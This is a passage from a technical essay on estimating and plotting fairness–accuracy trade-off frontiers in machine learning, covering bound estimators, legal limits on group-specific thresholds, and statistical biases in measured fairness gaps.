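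They then searched automatically through 729 variants of the best architecture, DPN, together with its hyperparameters. They compared the results with standard networks that used one of three existing fairness methods. These are some of the results on VGGFace2, the larger dataset.

| Network | Error | Rank disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the search | 3.66% | 0.23 |
| Standard DPN, no fairness method | 3.56% | 0.27 |
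| Standard DPN with SensitiveNets | 4.76% | 0.34 |
| Standard ReXNet with SensitiveNets | 4.75% | 0.25 |

The searched network dominates every standard network combined with a fairness method. It doesn't dominate the plain DPN, which has a slightly lower error, so the abstract's claim that it dominates all other high-performance architectures is too strong for this dataset. The fairness methods were also weak baselines, since all three increased DPN's disparity.

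On CelebA, the other dataset, the best searched network had an error of 3.22% and a disparity of 1.96. ArcFace, the standard comparison network, had errors of at least 9.1% and disparities of at least 2.7 with the fairness methods applied. But the version of ArcFace used in that comparison started with an error of 11.3%, while the paper elsewhere reports an error of 4.35% for ArcFace on the same dataset. Part of the searched network's advantage may therefore come from the weak base model used for comparison.

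Combining the approaches had unpredictable results. One fairness method, which flips some training labels at random, reduced one searched network's disparity on CelebA from 2.18 to 0.03 while raising its error from 3.25% to 5.20%. The same method more than doubled the disparity of the other two searched networks and raised their errors to over 12%. A developer who tested it on only one network would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of the others.

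Architecture search is therefore worth including for images, where group-specific thresholds may not apply. This task, for example, ranks photos and has no approval threshold to adjust. The main drawback of architecture search is the number of models to train. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* makes this objection to an earlier hyperparameter search, which trained hundreds of models and would be infeasible for large ones.

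### What a single score hides

When a plot has many methods, hypervolume can be used to rank them by a single number. It measures how much of the plot a frontier dominates, up to a fixed reference point. With two axes, it is an area. Suppose the reference point is an accuracy of 0.60 and a gap of 0.25. Method X produces one model, with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.05. Method Y produces two models, one with an accuracy of 0.70 and a gap of 0, and the other with an accuracy of 0.80 and a gap of 0.10.

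hypervolume of X = (0.25 − 0.05) × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.040

hypervolume of Y = 0.10 × (0.70 − 0.60) + 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.040

The scores are equal, but only Y includes a model at parity, and only Y's frontier shows a ten-point drop in accuracy. The reference point also affects the ranking. Y scores higher with a reference accuracy of 0.50 (0.065 to 0.060), but X scores higher with 0.65 (0.030 to 0.0275).

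Han, Baldwin and Cohn propose a similar score, the area under the trade-off curve, to avoid the usual practice of picking one model per method and comparing those. To show the problem with this practice, they compared four methods for reducing bias in a system that predicts people's professions from short biographies. They picked the models using seven rules, such as highest accuracy or highest fairness within 5% of the original accuracy, and each of the four methods won under at least one rule.

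The area under the curve summarizes the whole curve in one number, which can mislead. The method with the largest area, 44.5, had a worse curve over most of the range than a method with an area of 44.0. Han, Baldwin and Cohn also offer a partial area, limited to the levels of accuracy and fairness that a user would accept. This is more useful to a lender with a legal limit on the gap, who can't use good results at larger gaps. Neither area measures slope, so a claim that a frontier is flat needs to be supported by the accuracy at several stated gaps, including the smallest one reached.

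### When group-specific thresholds are not allowed

A frontier built with group-specific thresholds is useful only to a decision maker who can apply those thresholds. The U.S. Code (2011) forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Hou and Zhang note that the Supreme Court has banned the use of race in US college admissions. Even where group-specific thresholds are lawful, the decision maker needs to know each person's group when deciding, which Defrance and colleagues say is often infeasible.

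Methods differ in when they need that information.

| Method | Group needed in training | Group needed for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model without group as an input | no | no |
| Reweighing or a training penalty, without group as an input | yes | no |
| Thresholds adjusted by the inferred probability of group membership | yes | no |
| Group-specific thresholds | yes | yes |

The third method still treats people differently based on the group they seem to belong to, so it may face some of the same legal objections.

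The lender from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Half of group A and 10% of group B had a high probability of repaying, while 10% of group A and half of group B had a low one. The remaining 40% of each group was in the middle band. For simplicity, suppose everyone in the high band has a probability of 0.9 and everyone in the low band has a probability of 0.1. Suppose also that the application form gives no clue to an applicant's group beyond this probability.

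| Demographic parity gap | Best accuracy with group membership | Best accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 78% | 78% |
| 20 points | 77% | 66% |
| 0 | 74% | 54% |

If the lender may not use group membership, changing decisions in the middle band affects both groups equally and doesn't change the gap. The lender can narrow the gap only by rejecting people who are 90% likely to repay or approving people who are 90% likely to default. Rejecting the whole high band closes the gap, but accuracy is then only four points higher than if the lender rejected everyone. With a negligibility margin of 0.01, the first half of the frontier is flat for a lender that may use group membership and very steep for one that may not. Real application forms usually contain some information about group, so the difference would be smaller.

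Hou and Zhang reach a related result for the equal opportunity gap. When the classifier can use group membership, the slope of the best achievable frontier can't exceed the share of all applicants who are in the better-off group and truly positive. That share is 33% for this lender, so narrowing the gap by 10 points along that frontier lowers accuracy by at most 3.3 points. When the classifier can't use group membership, there is no such fixed limit, and for some populations the frontier keeps getting steeper as the permitted gap shrinks.

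A developer should therefore draw separate frontiers for methods that use group membership at decision time and methods that don't, and label them clearly. An employer that isn't allowed to use different cut-offs for different groups can't cite the first frontier as evidence that it could have closed the gap with little loss of accuracy.

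## Estimating how good the frontier could be

The plot covers only the methods a developer has tried, so it can't show what an untried one would have achieved. To check this directly, the developer can estimate the best achievable frontier and measure how far the trained models fall below it.

shortfall at gap x = best achievable accuracy with a gap of at most x − accuracy of the developer's best model within that gap

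real loss from closing the gap = plotted loss + shortfall at the wide end − shortfall at parity

Suppose the lender's team trains only crude models, which reach 74% accuracy at every demographic parity gap from 40 points to 0. The plot shows no loss of accuracy, but the best achievable accuracy for these applicants falls from 78% at a 40-point gap to 74% at parity, so the real loss is 4 points. This loss doesn't appear in the plot because the models fall short of the best frontier by 4 points at the 40-point gap and by 0 at parity. If they had fallen short by 3 points everywhere, the plot would have shown the correct loss, with every accuracy 3 points too low. However, a team whose models are well below the best frontier has no reason to assume that the shortfall is the same at every gap, so its flat plot is weak evidence about the tradeoff in the task itself.

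### From predicted probabilities alone

Sharma and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only each person's group and the probability that their true label is positive. It uses no features or true labels and doesn't require training a fair model.

1. Split the people at random into two parts.
2. On the first part, estimate each group's share of the population. For the equal opportunity gap, estimate the share of the population who are in each group and truly positive, by adding up probabilities.
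3. Choose a price λ on the gap and calculate each group's threshold with the formulas given earlier for the best achievable frontier.
4. Apply the thresholds to the second part. An approved person with probability p adds 1 − p to the expected number of errors, and a rejected person adds p. Calculate the gap from the same decisions.
5. Repeat with other values of λ. For demographic parity, λ never has to exceed the larger group's share of the population, so a search that keeps halving the range soon finds the λ for any target gap.

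The calculations below use eight invented applicants and leave out the split. The four in group A have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.2, and the four in group B have 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1.

| λ | Thresholds (A, B) | Approved in A | Approved in B | Demographic parity gap | Expected errors | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.55 | 0.7 | 50 points | 2.10 | 73.75% |
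| 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.45 | 0 | 2.30 | 71.25% |

Sharma and colleagues tested the estimator on synthetic data with known probabilities, on an image dataset where the share of people who chose a label served as its probability, and on Adult with probabilities from a logistic regression. They compared it with exponentiated gradient and three other ways of tracing a frontier. Averaged over five runs, their estimate was at least as good as every other method's curve, with one exception, and it varied the least. Many of the other curves fell short even at the end where fairness imposed no constraint, and this kind of uneven shortfall can flatten a plot.

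The exception was MIFPO, a method that optimizes a different limit. Its demographic parity curve was usually better than the one Sharma and colleagues estimated. They explain that there may be no rule that can reach MIFPO's limit, so a large distance from it doesn't prove that a model is poor.

The estimate's accuracy depends on the predicted probabilities. If applicants with a predicted probability of 0.9 actually repay 80% of the time, the estimated accuracy for them is 10 points too high. Probabilities can also be right on average but uninformative. A logistic regression that misses important patterns gives the best frontier achievable from its scores alone, but a better model could reach a higher one. A developer should therefore use the strongest model available and check its calibration within each group.

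The formal guarantee also requires about 860,000 people in the second part of the split to ensure with 95% confidence that the estimated error rate at one value of λ is accurate to within one percentage point. This is a worst-case figure, and typical errors are much smaller. The guarantee doesn't yet cover the search over λ, because the data determine which value is tried next.

### A grid of threshold pairs

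Wilms and Heitz use a simpler method that does use true labels. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people from the Adult dataset, without sex as a feature, and used it to score 40,222 others. They then combined each of 100 thresholds for women with each of 100 for men, measured accuracy and the demographic parity gap for all 10,000 pairs, and kept the pairs that no other pair dominated.

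For comparison, Wilms and Heitz ran PF-SMG, a training method designed to trace the whole frontier by improving accuracy and fairness together. The grid's frontier clearly dominated PF-SMG's. The grid had an advantage because its thresholds depended on sex, which PF-SMG had no access to. They argue that this doesn't explain the difference. At the most accurate point, the best threshold is 0.5 for everyone, so knowing a person's sex doesn't help, yet PF-SMG was still less accurate. It had approved a gradually rising share of people around 0.5 instead of applying a sharp cut-off.

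The argument works for that end of the frontier but is weaker near parity, where the best thresholds for men and women differ. At a gap of 0.05, PF-SMG had in effect used the other features to learn different thresholds for the two groups, but only roughly, and some of its shortfall there may come from not having people's sex as an input. Wilms and Heitz also chose the best pairs on the same data they used to report the results, but with 40,222 people this probably makes the grid look only slightly better than it is.

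A shortfall this clear is still useful to a developer. Anyone who plotted only PF-SMG's models would have misjudged how well an ordinary logistic regression with simple thresholds could do, and checking this takes minutes.

The theory behind the grid covers one fairness score at a time. It doesn't cover equalized odds, which constrains two rates at once.

### When the best rule selects the wrong people

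For some fairness measures, a rule on the best achievable frontier can be one that few people would accept. In an example from Wilms and Heitz, a medical treatment benefits a sick patient by 1 and harms a healthy one by 1. The clinic gains 1 for each sick patient it treats and loses 0.5 for each healthy one. The fairness gap is the difference in average benefit between the two groups.

Suppose one group benefits more on average, and the clinic wants to close the gap by lowering that group's average benefit. It could stop treating a patient who is 80% likely to be sick, or start treating one who is 20% likely to be sick.

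| Change | Effect on the patient's expected benefit | Effect on the clinic's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stop treating a patient at 80% | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Start treating a patient at 20% | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Both changes narrow the gap equally, but the clinic loses less by harming the patient who is probably healthy. In the synthetic population that Wilms and Heitz studied, the best rule eventually treats everyone in the better-off group. To narrow the gap further, it withholds treatment from the patients most likely to be sick while continuing to treat those least likely to be. Rules of this kind made up most of the frontier, covering every gap below 0.18.

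This is an extreme form of levelling down. A frontier that includes these rules can look flatter than one limited to rules a clinic would use. Rules that never prefer the less likely patients had much lower utility at parity. Anyone using an estimated frontier as a benchmark should therefore check who gets selected at each point.

### Bounds that can't register a loss

Another family of estimators searches over combinations of error rates instead of decision rules. *FACT* (Kim, Chen and Talwalkar, 2020) starts with the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives in each group. Accuracy and most fairness gaps depend only on these counts, so an optimizer can search for the counts with the highest accuracy at each gap without training a model.

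The difficulty is deciding which counts to allow. In the model-agnostic version of FACT, the counts only have to add up to the right number of positives and negatives in each group. A perfect classifier always meets that condition and has an equalized odds gap of 0. The bound is therefore 100% accuracy at every gap for any dataset, even one whose only feature is a random number.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, confirmed the weakness in practice by running their own estimator with only these loose conditions. The estimated accuracy was very close to 100% for every permitted equalized odds gap. Kim and colleagues do warn that their bound should be read relative to the Bayes error, which they put at about 0.12 for the Adult dataset. Accounting for that error lowers the bound to about 88% but leaves it flat.

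Chai and colleagues add more conditions. Their method estimates a frontier for one kind of model, such as a particular neural network design.

1. Train the network several times with no fairness constraint and record its overall accuracy.
2. Record its accuracy within each group. Also train it on each group alone, and keep whichever accuracy is higher for that group.
3. Treat the true positive rate and true negative rate in each group as four unknowns.
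4. For each permitted gap, find the four rates that give the highest accuracy without exceeding the recorded accuracy overall or in either group.

The resulting equalized odds frontier was almost flat on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Chai and colleagues conclude that equalized odds has no inherent trade-off with accuracy. The conditions in step 4 are too weak to support that conclusion, because they can produce a flat frontier for almost any task.

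Suppose the base rates are 30% and 10%, and the unconstrained network is 81% accurate in the first group and 92% in the second. A true positive rate of 42.5% and a true negative rate of 97.5% in both groups would give exactly those accuracies:

0.3 × 0.425 + 0.7 × 0.975 = 0.81

0.1 × 0.425 + 0.9 × 0.975 = 0.92

These rates satisfy every condition and have no gap, so the estimated frontier is perfectly flat. Whenever two groups have different base rates, one pair of rates solves the two equations, and the frontier is flat if both rates are between 0 and 1. The method doesn't check whether the network could produce these rates.

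The paper's other results suggest a real loss. Chai and colleagues retrained the last layer of each network with a separate adjustment for each group. They also derived a formula for the accuracy lost at exact parity, assuming that scores follow normal distributions with equal variance. Each gap below is the sum of the differences in true positive and true negative rates.

| Dataset | Unconstrained accuracy and gap | Retrained accuracy and gap | Predicted loss at parity |
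|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65.6%, 38.9 points | 63.9%, 1.0 points | 1.3 points |
| CelebA | 82.7%, 26.4 points | 81.5%, 3.0 points | 2.9 points |
| Adult | 85.2%, 20.7 points | 83.5%, 3.1 points | 4.4 points |

A developer with a negligibility margin of 0.01 would find a trade-off on all three datasets, though a better method might still reduce it.

Bounds of this kind are more informative for demographic parity. When base rates differ, a perfect predictor violates demographic parity, so the bound on accuracy falls as the gap in selection rates closes. Chai and colleagues also prove that if base rates differ, a classifier that satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds can't be more accurate than one that gives everyone the same decision.

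### Bounds tied to a model

FACT also has a model-specific version, which starts from one trained classifier and allows only the error rates reachable by randomly changing some of its decisions. Kim and colleagues consider this version more realistic. Unlike the model-agnostic bound, which can be too high, this frontier can be too low, because random changes ignore information that better thresholds would use. Chai and colleagues prove that adding thresholds gives higher accuracy at the same gap if each group's curve of true against false positive rates is concave. In their experiments, several fairness methods did better than this frontier.

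These estimates can be far apart, as in the lender example. As before, everyone in the high band has a probability of 0.9 and everyone in the low band has 0.1. The most accurate rule has an equalized odds gap of 24.6 points.

| Estimate | Accuracy with no constraint | Accuracy at equalized odds | Apparent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACT, model-agnostic | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Chai and colleagues' conditions | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0 |
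| Best achievable | 78.0% | 76.7% | 1.3 points |
| FACT, model-specific | 78.0% | 69.3% | 8.7 points |

The best achievable rule uses thresholds of about 0.61 in group A and 0.39 in group B. Someone who relied on either of the first two estimates would conclude that equalized odds doesn't reduce accuracy, while someone who relied on the last would think it reduces accuracy a lot.

A frontier can also be estimated for a class of models, which is broader than one trained model but narrower than every possible rule. Taufiq and colleagues do this by training a single neural network that takes the weight on fairness as an extra input. Changing that input after training traces the whole curve, and the method uses at most a tenth of the computing needed to train a separate model for each point. They then put confidence intervals around the curve.

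The right estimate depends on the question. If a lender has to use a simple points-based scorecard, the frontier for scorecards shows the best combinations of fairness and accuracy it could achieve. Determining whether fairness reduces accuracy in the task itself requires an estimate that covers every possible rule.

### Separating weak methods from limited data

Wang and colleagues use an estimate of the best achievable frontier to divide unfairness by its source. Epistemic discrimination comes from choices in building the model, and better methods could remove it. They measure it as the distance between a model and the frontier. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data and determines where the frontier lies, so no training method can remove it while the inputs stay the same.

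To find the frontier, they also search over error rates, but use a result by the statistician David Blackwell to exclude impossible ones. Because a decision only summarizes the features, someone who sees just the decision can't win more in any bet about people's groups and labels than someone who sees all the features.

The lender's case shows how this works. Chai and colleagues' conditions allow a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 78% in both groups. Consider a bet on group A that pays 2 for each approved applicant who repays and loses 3 for each one who defaults. Among 100 applicants in group A, 66 would repay. The proposed rates approve 51.48 repayers and 7.48 defaulters, for a payoff of

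2 × 51.48 − 3 × 7.48 = 80.5

With all the lender's information, the best strategy is to approve everyone with a probability above 0.6. That means 51.5 repayers and 8.5 defaulters, for a payoff of

2 × 51.5 − 3 × 8.5 = 77.5

The proposed rates win more than the information allows, so no rule can achieve them.

There are infinitely many such bets. The algorithm starts with the loose conditions, finds the most accurate error rates that satisfy them, and then finds the bet whose condition those rates violate by the widest margin. It adds that condition and repeats. The bound falls towards the true frontier with each round. Wang and colleagues used 20 rounds. The main input is a model that predicts each person's group and label together from the features. The frontier doesn't require group membership as an input to the decision, though a user can include it.

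On Adult and COMPAS, two existing fairness methods came close to the bound: Reduction, which works during training, and FairProjection, which adjusts a trained model's probabilities. The true frontier must lie between the methods' results and the bound, so the small gap shows that both are close to it. Wang and colleagues conclude that new methods have little left to gain on these datasets.

This result holds for an idealized setting in which the methods are trained on the entire dataset and tested on samples from it, as if the dataset were the whole population. That removes estimation error, so the result doesn't show how close the methods come to the bound on new people. Chai and colleagues object that outside such a setting, the bound depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate well.

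In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the data instead of the method. They erased each feature with a probability of 10% for men in Adult and for white defendants in COMPAS. For women and Black defendants, they used 10%, then 50%, then 70%. They filled each blank with the feature's most common value. As more of one group's data went missing, the estimated frontier fell, and so did Reduction's results. A developer in this position should collect the missing data, since trying more fairness methods won't help.

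A limit set by the data may therefore still be avoidable. It may also reflect errors in the data, since Wang and colleagues treat the recorded labels as true when they estimate the frontier.

### Using limits from both sides

Trained models give a lower limit on the best achievable frontier, and a valid bound gives an upper limit. Together they limit the real loss from closing a gap:

- smallest possible loss = accuracy of the best trained model with no constraint − upper bound at parity
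- largest possible loss = upper bound with no constraint − accuracy of the best trained model at parity

Suppose the lender's trained models reach 77.5% accuracy with no constraint and 73% at parity, and the upper bounds on achievable accuracy are 78.5% and 74.5%. The true loss in accuracy from requiring parity is then between 3.0 points (77.5 − 74.5) and 5.5 points (78.5 − 73). Leaving sampling error aside, the lender can conclude that there is a trade-off, because even the smallest possible loss exceeds the negligibility margin of 0.02, or 2 points.

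If the bound were 78.5% at every gap, as a loose bound might be, the smallest possible loss would work out to 77.5 − 78.5 = −1 point. A loss can't be negative, so the real loss could be anywhere from 0 to 5.5 points. A flat bound is compatible with a flat frontier but isn't evidence for one. To show that the loss is small, the lender needs trained models at parity whose accuracy is close to the upper bound for unconstrained models.

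### Less discriminatory alternatives

In US discrimination law, a less discriminatory alternative is another practice that meets the decision maker's needs with less inequality. In an employment case, a claimant first shows that a practice has a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages a protected group, intentionally or not. The employer can respond that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that the employer refused to adopt. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, but it didn't change the employment statute, which also lets individuals sue.

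The estimators could provide different evidence in such a case. A trained model that matches the contested one on accuracy with a smaller gap is direct proof that an alternative exists. A bound above the contested model does not prove this, because the bound may be unattainable. A contested model's closeness to a valid upper bound supports the employer, although better inputs might still produce an alternative. The ban on group-specific cut-offs in employment tests limits the use of Sharma and colleagues' estimator and Wilms and Heitz's grid, while Wang and colleagues' bound can leave group membership out.

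Few claimants can afford to train a rival to a large commercial model, and the developer may not share its data. Sarah Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose training small models and extrapolating their frontier to the contested model's size. According to Wilms and Heitz, the claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and how much data it was trained on.

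As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a claimant trains models on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 records, and the best accuracies with a gap of at most 0.05 are 74%, 77% and 78.5%. The second doubling of the data added half as much accuracy as the first. If that pattern continues, a model trained on 64,000 records would reach about 79.9% within the same gap limit. If the contested model used that many records and has an accuracy of 78% with a gap of 0.15, the extrapolation suggests that a better alternative exists.

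The conclusion depends on the pattern continuing far beyond the sizes the claimant tested. Cen and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, so its accuracy for a real lender's or employer's model is unknown. A court might also want to see an actual alternative model, which an extrapolated frontier doesn't provide. The frontier could still help a claimant decide whether training one is worth the expense, or support a request for access to the developer's data.

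## How small samples distort the plotted points

Every point on an empirical frontier is estimated from a finite test set, and the fairness gap is usually estimated from far fewer people than accuracy is. The employer's model, for example, had an accuracy of 96% and a 30-point gap in recall. If the employer's 10,000 applicants are the test set, all of them count towards accuracy, but only the 400 qualified applicants in group A and the 100 in group B count towards recall.

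### The standard error of a gap

A different 10,000 applicants would have given slightly different figures, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a rate r measured on n people, it is √(r(1 − r)/n). The two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and the squares add up:

standard error of the gap = √(r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B)

= √(0.5 × 0.5/400 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

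A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 39 points.

| Figure | Measured value | People it rests on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.0% | 10,000 | ±0.4 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 5.2 points | 5,000 and 5,000 | ±0.7 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 30 points | 400 and 100 | ±9.2 points |

The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size. To narrow the last interval to ±2 points, the employer would need about 21 times as many applicants in the same mix, or 214,000. Testing more people from group B alone wouldn't be enough, because group A's 400 qualified applicants contribute ±4.9 points by themselves.

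The formula is unreliable for rates close to 0 or 1. If a rule rejects all 100 qualified applicants in group B, the formula gives that group's recall a standard error of 0. But a rule with a true recall of 3% would reject all 100 about one time in twenty. Each interval also applies to only one point, so an interval for the whole curve has to be wider.

### Why measured gaps are too large near parity

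Suppose a model truly has a recall of 40% in both groups. In one test set group A might come out 5 points ahead, and in another group B might. The signed differences average out to 0, but the fairness gap ignores the sign, so both test sets show a gap of 5 points. The standard error here is 5.5 points, and with roughly normal errors

expected measured gap at true parity = standard error × √(2/π) = 5.5 × 0.80 = 4.4 points

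The bias fades as the true gap grows, because the sign then rarely flips. With the same standard error, the averages are as follows.

| True gap | Average measured gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 points |
| 5 points | 6.1 points |
| 10 points | 10.1 points |
| 20 points | 20.0 points |

On the plot, this pushes the leftmost models to the right and barely moves the others. A frontier that reaches parity will seem to stop about four points short, and a developer may strengthen the fairness constraint to remove a gap that doesn't exist. Recording the signed difference (group A minus group B) next to the gap avoids this, especially when the developer averages over several test sets.

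### Many groups

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that six ways of combining many groups' rates into one number all gave results that were too high on average, and that the excess grew with the number of groups. The six measures were the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates, the largest and the average distance from the mean, the variance, and an inequality index. They tested these on 5,000 simulated people divided equally among 5 to 150 groups with known true rates. A model could therefore look more unequal by language than by age simply because the data contain more languages than age bands.

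For the variance, the size of the bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people, all with a true rate of 80%. Each group's squared standard error is 0.8 × 0.2/50 = 0.0032, so the measured variance between groups averages 0.0032 even though the true variance is 0. That corresponds to a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points, and the highest and lowest measured rates would typically be about 28 points apart.

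Since the bias is known, a developer can subtract it, and set the result to 0 if it comes out negative. With two groups, the correction becomes

corrected gap² = measured gap² − standard error²

The employer's 30-point gap barely changes, to 29.6 points. A measured gap of 4.4 points with a standard error of 5.5 becomes 0.

Developers often calculate intervals for such measures by bootstrapping: they draw many new samples from the test set, with replacement, and recalculate the measure each time. This fails here because the measured rates already contain one round of sampling error and the resampling adds another. In the example with 100 groups, the variance in the bootstrap samples would average about 0.0063, so subtracting 0.0032 removes only half of the bias. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the bias from both rounds. The table shows how often a 95% bootstrap interval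 contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations.

| True rates and group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same rates, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues then trained a gradient boosting model on Adult and compared five racial groups and eight age groups. Some groups were tiny, such as people over 85, who made up 0.1% of the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but both double-corrected intervals included 0. The rates may still differ, since an interval that includes 0 can also include large differences. The correction works only for the variance, so a developer who plots the largest difference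 between groups would have to switch the fairness axis to the variance to use it.

### Picking winners

Choosing the models that look best creates an error in the other direction. Suppose a developer trains 50 equally accurate models, each with a true gap of 5 points and a standard error of 4.7. Any one of them has a 9.7% chance of a measured gap under 1 point. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one model falls under 1 point would be

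1 − (1 − 0.097)^50 = 99.4%

The smallest of the 50 measured gaps would average about 0.2 points.

One model with a lucky measurement can remove the rest of the frontier. Suppose its measured accuracy is 96.0% and its measured gap is 0.2 points. The employer's rule that lowers group A's recall and raises group B's has an accuracy of 95.7% and a true gap of zero, but the upward bias gives it an average measured gap of 4.1 points. The lucky model will usually dominate it. The frontier then shrinks to a single point near parity, which suggests there is no trade-off, although none of the 50 models has a true gap below 5 points.

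The same thing happens whenever developers tune a model. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, note that the setting with the lowest measured error can differ considerably from the best one, particularly when data are scarce. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) shows theoretically that, with enough data, the measured frontier approximates every truly optimal model but can also include models that are near-optimal on only some of the objectives. The lucky model is an example, because it is accurate but only appears to have a small gap.

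### What a shared test set changes

The 99.4% figure is too high for most real searches. All 50 models face the same 500 qualified applicants and tend to misjudge the same ones, so their errors are correlated. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this overlap for 66 image classifiers. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. If the errors in the developer's 50 measured gaps had a correlation of 0.9, the chance that at least one model falls under 1 point would drop to roughly 40%.

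Correlation causes a different problem by moving all the points together. If group B's 100 qualified applicants happen to be unusually easy to recognize, every model looks fairer than it is. The models' order may still be right, but the whole frontier is too far to the left.

Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models can be evaluated on the same test set. With 50,000 images, a standard bound allows up to 257,397 models with at most a 5% chance that any measured accuracy is off by more than one point. Taking the models' similarity into account raises that number about fourfold. The bound is much looser for recall in a small group, because for k models chosen without looking at the n test cases, the possible error grows with √(log k / n). With 95% confidence, the usual version of this bound, Hoeffding's inequality, guarantees that the measured accuracies of all 50 models on the employer's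 10,000 applicants are within 2 points of their true values. For recall in group B, where n is 100, the margin is 19.5 points.

### Fresh data for the final report

The remedy is to measure the chosen models again on people whose data was not used to choose them. On this fresh data, the lucky model's signed gap averages 5 points, its true value.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) retrained models at random, picked the one out of 100 with the smallest gap in selection rates on an evaluation set, and measured it again on a separate test set. They repeated this 2,000 times. On Adult, the chosen model's gap on the test set was 0.6 to 4.5 points smaller than the average model's, depending on the kind of model and the retraining method. All of these reductions were statistically significant, but there were no statistically significant reductions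 on German Credit, a much smaller dataset.

Laufer and colleagues also checked how often the chosen model had the smallest test-set gap of the 100 models. On Adult, it did 30% to 73% of the time. On German Credit, it did at most 1.75% of the time, compared with 1% for a random pick. The gap on German Credit was already tiny, so there was little room to reduce it, but a frontier built from the evaluation figures alone would still have shown an improvement.

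Fresh data can also change which models are on the frontier. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned models on German Credit for precision and recall, using 20% of the data to choose models and another 20% to test them. They calculated hypervolume, the area of the plot that a frontier dominates, in two ways on the test data. The optimistic version uses the chosen models that no other chosen model dominates on that data. The pessimistic version uses the worst of the chosen models, since a user who trusted the validation figures might have picked one of those.

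| Settings tried, linear model | Validation | Test, optimistic | Test, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 0.597 |
| 500 | 0.634 | 0.592 | 0.564 |

Searching ten times as many settings made the validation frontier look clearly better, but test results got slightly worse on one measure and clearly worse on the other. The experiment used one small dataset and two performance measures rather than a fairness gap, but the same mechanism applies to fairness gaps. If developers deleted the models that are dominated on the test data, they would report only an optimistic version of the frontier.

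If a developer sees a disappointing frontier, adjusts the models and tests them again on the same people, the test set has become a second validation set.

### Noise from training

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of one particular model's gap. If the developer retrains on another sample from the same population, or just with a different random seed, the new model may have a truly different gap. When each retrained model gets its own fresh test set, the two sources of variation add up:

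variance of the measured gaps = variance from training + variance from testing

Suppose the signed gaps of 20 retrained models have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the standard error from testing is 4.7. The standard deviation from training is √(6² − 4.7²), or 3.7 points. Averaging the 20 gaps reduces the training part to about 0.8 points. But if the models all share one test set, averaging doesn't remove the testing error they have in common.

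An employer that has already chosen its model needs to worry only about test noise. Someone who claims that a method closes the gap with little loss of accuracy also has to account for training noise, because the next person to use the method will get a different model.

An experiment on a single random split of the data mixes a model's fairness with the luck of the split. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four kinds of model to reduce the difference in selection rates between men and women, using ten random splits. On mortgage applications from Boston, logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 percentage points, about twice that of any other model, but its best split had a gap of 6.7 points, smaller than any other model's best. On German Credit, its average gap was 9.2 points and its best was 0.8. A team that reported only each model's best split, deliberately or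 not, would have recommended the model with the largest average gap on both datasets.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) isolated the variation that comes from training by treating each of three full datasets as the whole population. They repeatedly drew samples of 3,000 people, trained 5,000 models on each sample and measured every model on the full dataset, which left almost no test noise. The largest and smallest gaps in selection rates often differed by about 20%, while accuracy varied by less than 5% for almost every combination of dataset and model.

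The lender's frontier suggests why. If retraining mostly changes decisions about borderline applicants, it can move selection rates a lot while hardly affecting accuracy. A developer who retrains many times can therefore find models that really are fairer, and a frontier through them can be flat over the range they cover. After about 60 models, though, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent on average. Hays and colleagues also expect retraining to make less difference for lenders with hundreds of thousands of records, because their models would vary less.

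### Benchmarks with little gap to close

If a single model's gap depends so much on chance, some of the unfairness that researchers set out to remove may come from chance too. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, investigated this by training 101 models per task, each on a different resample of the training data, and repeating the process for ten splits. For each person in the test set, they calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about that person:

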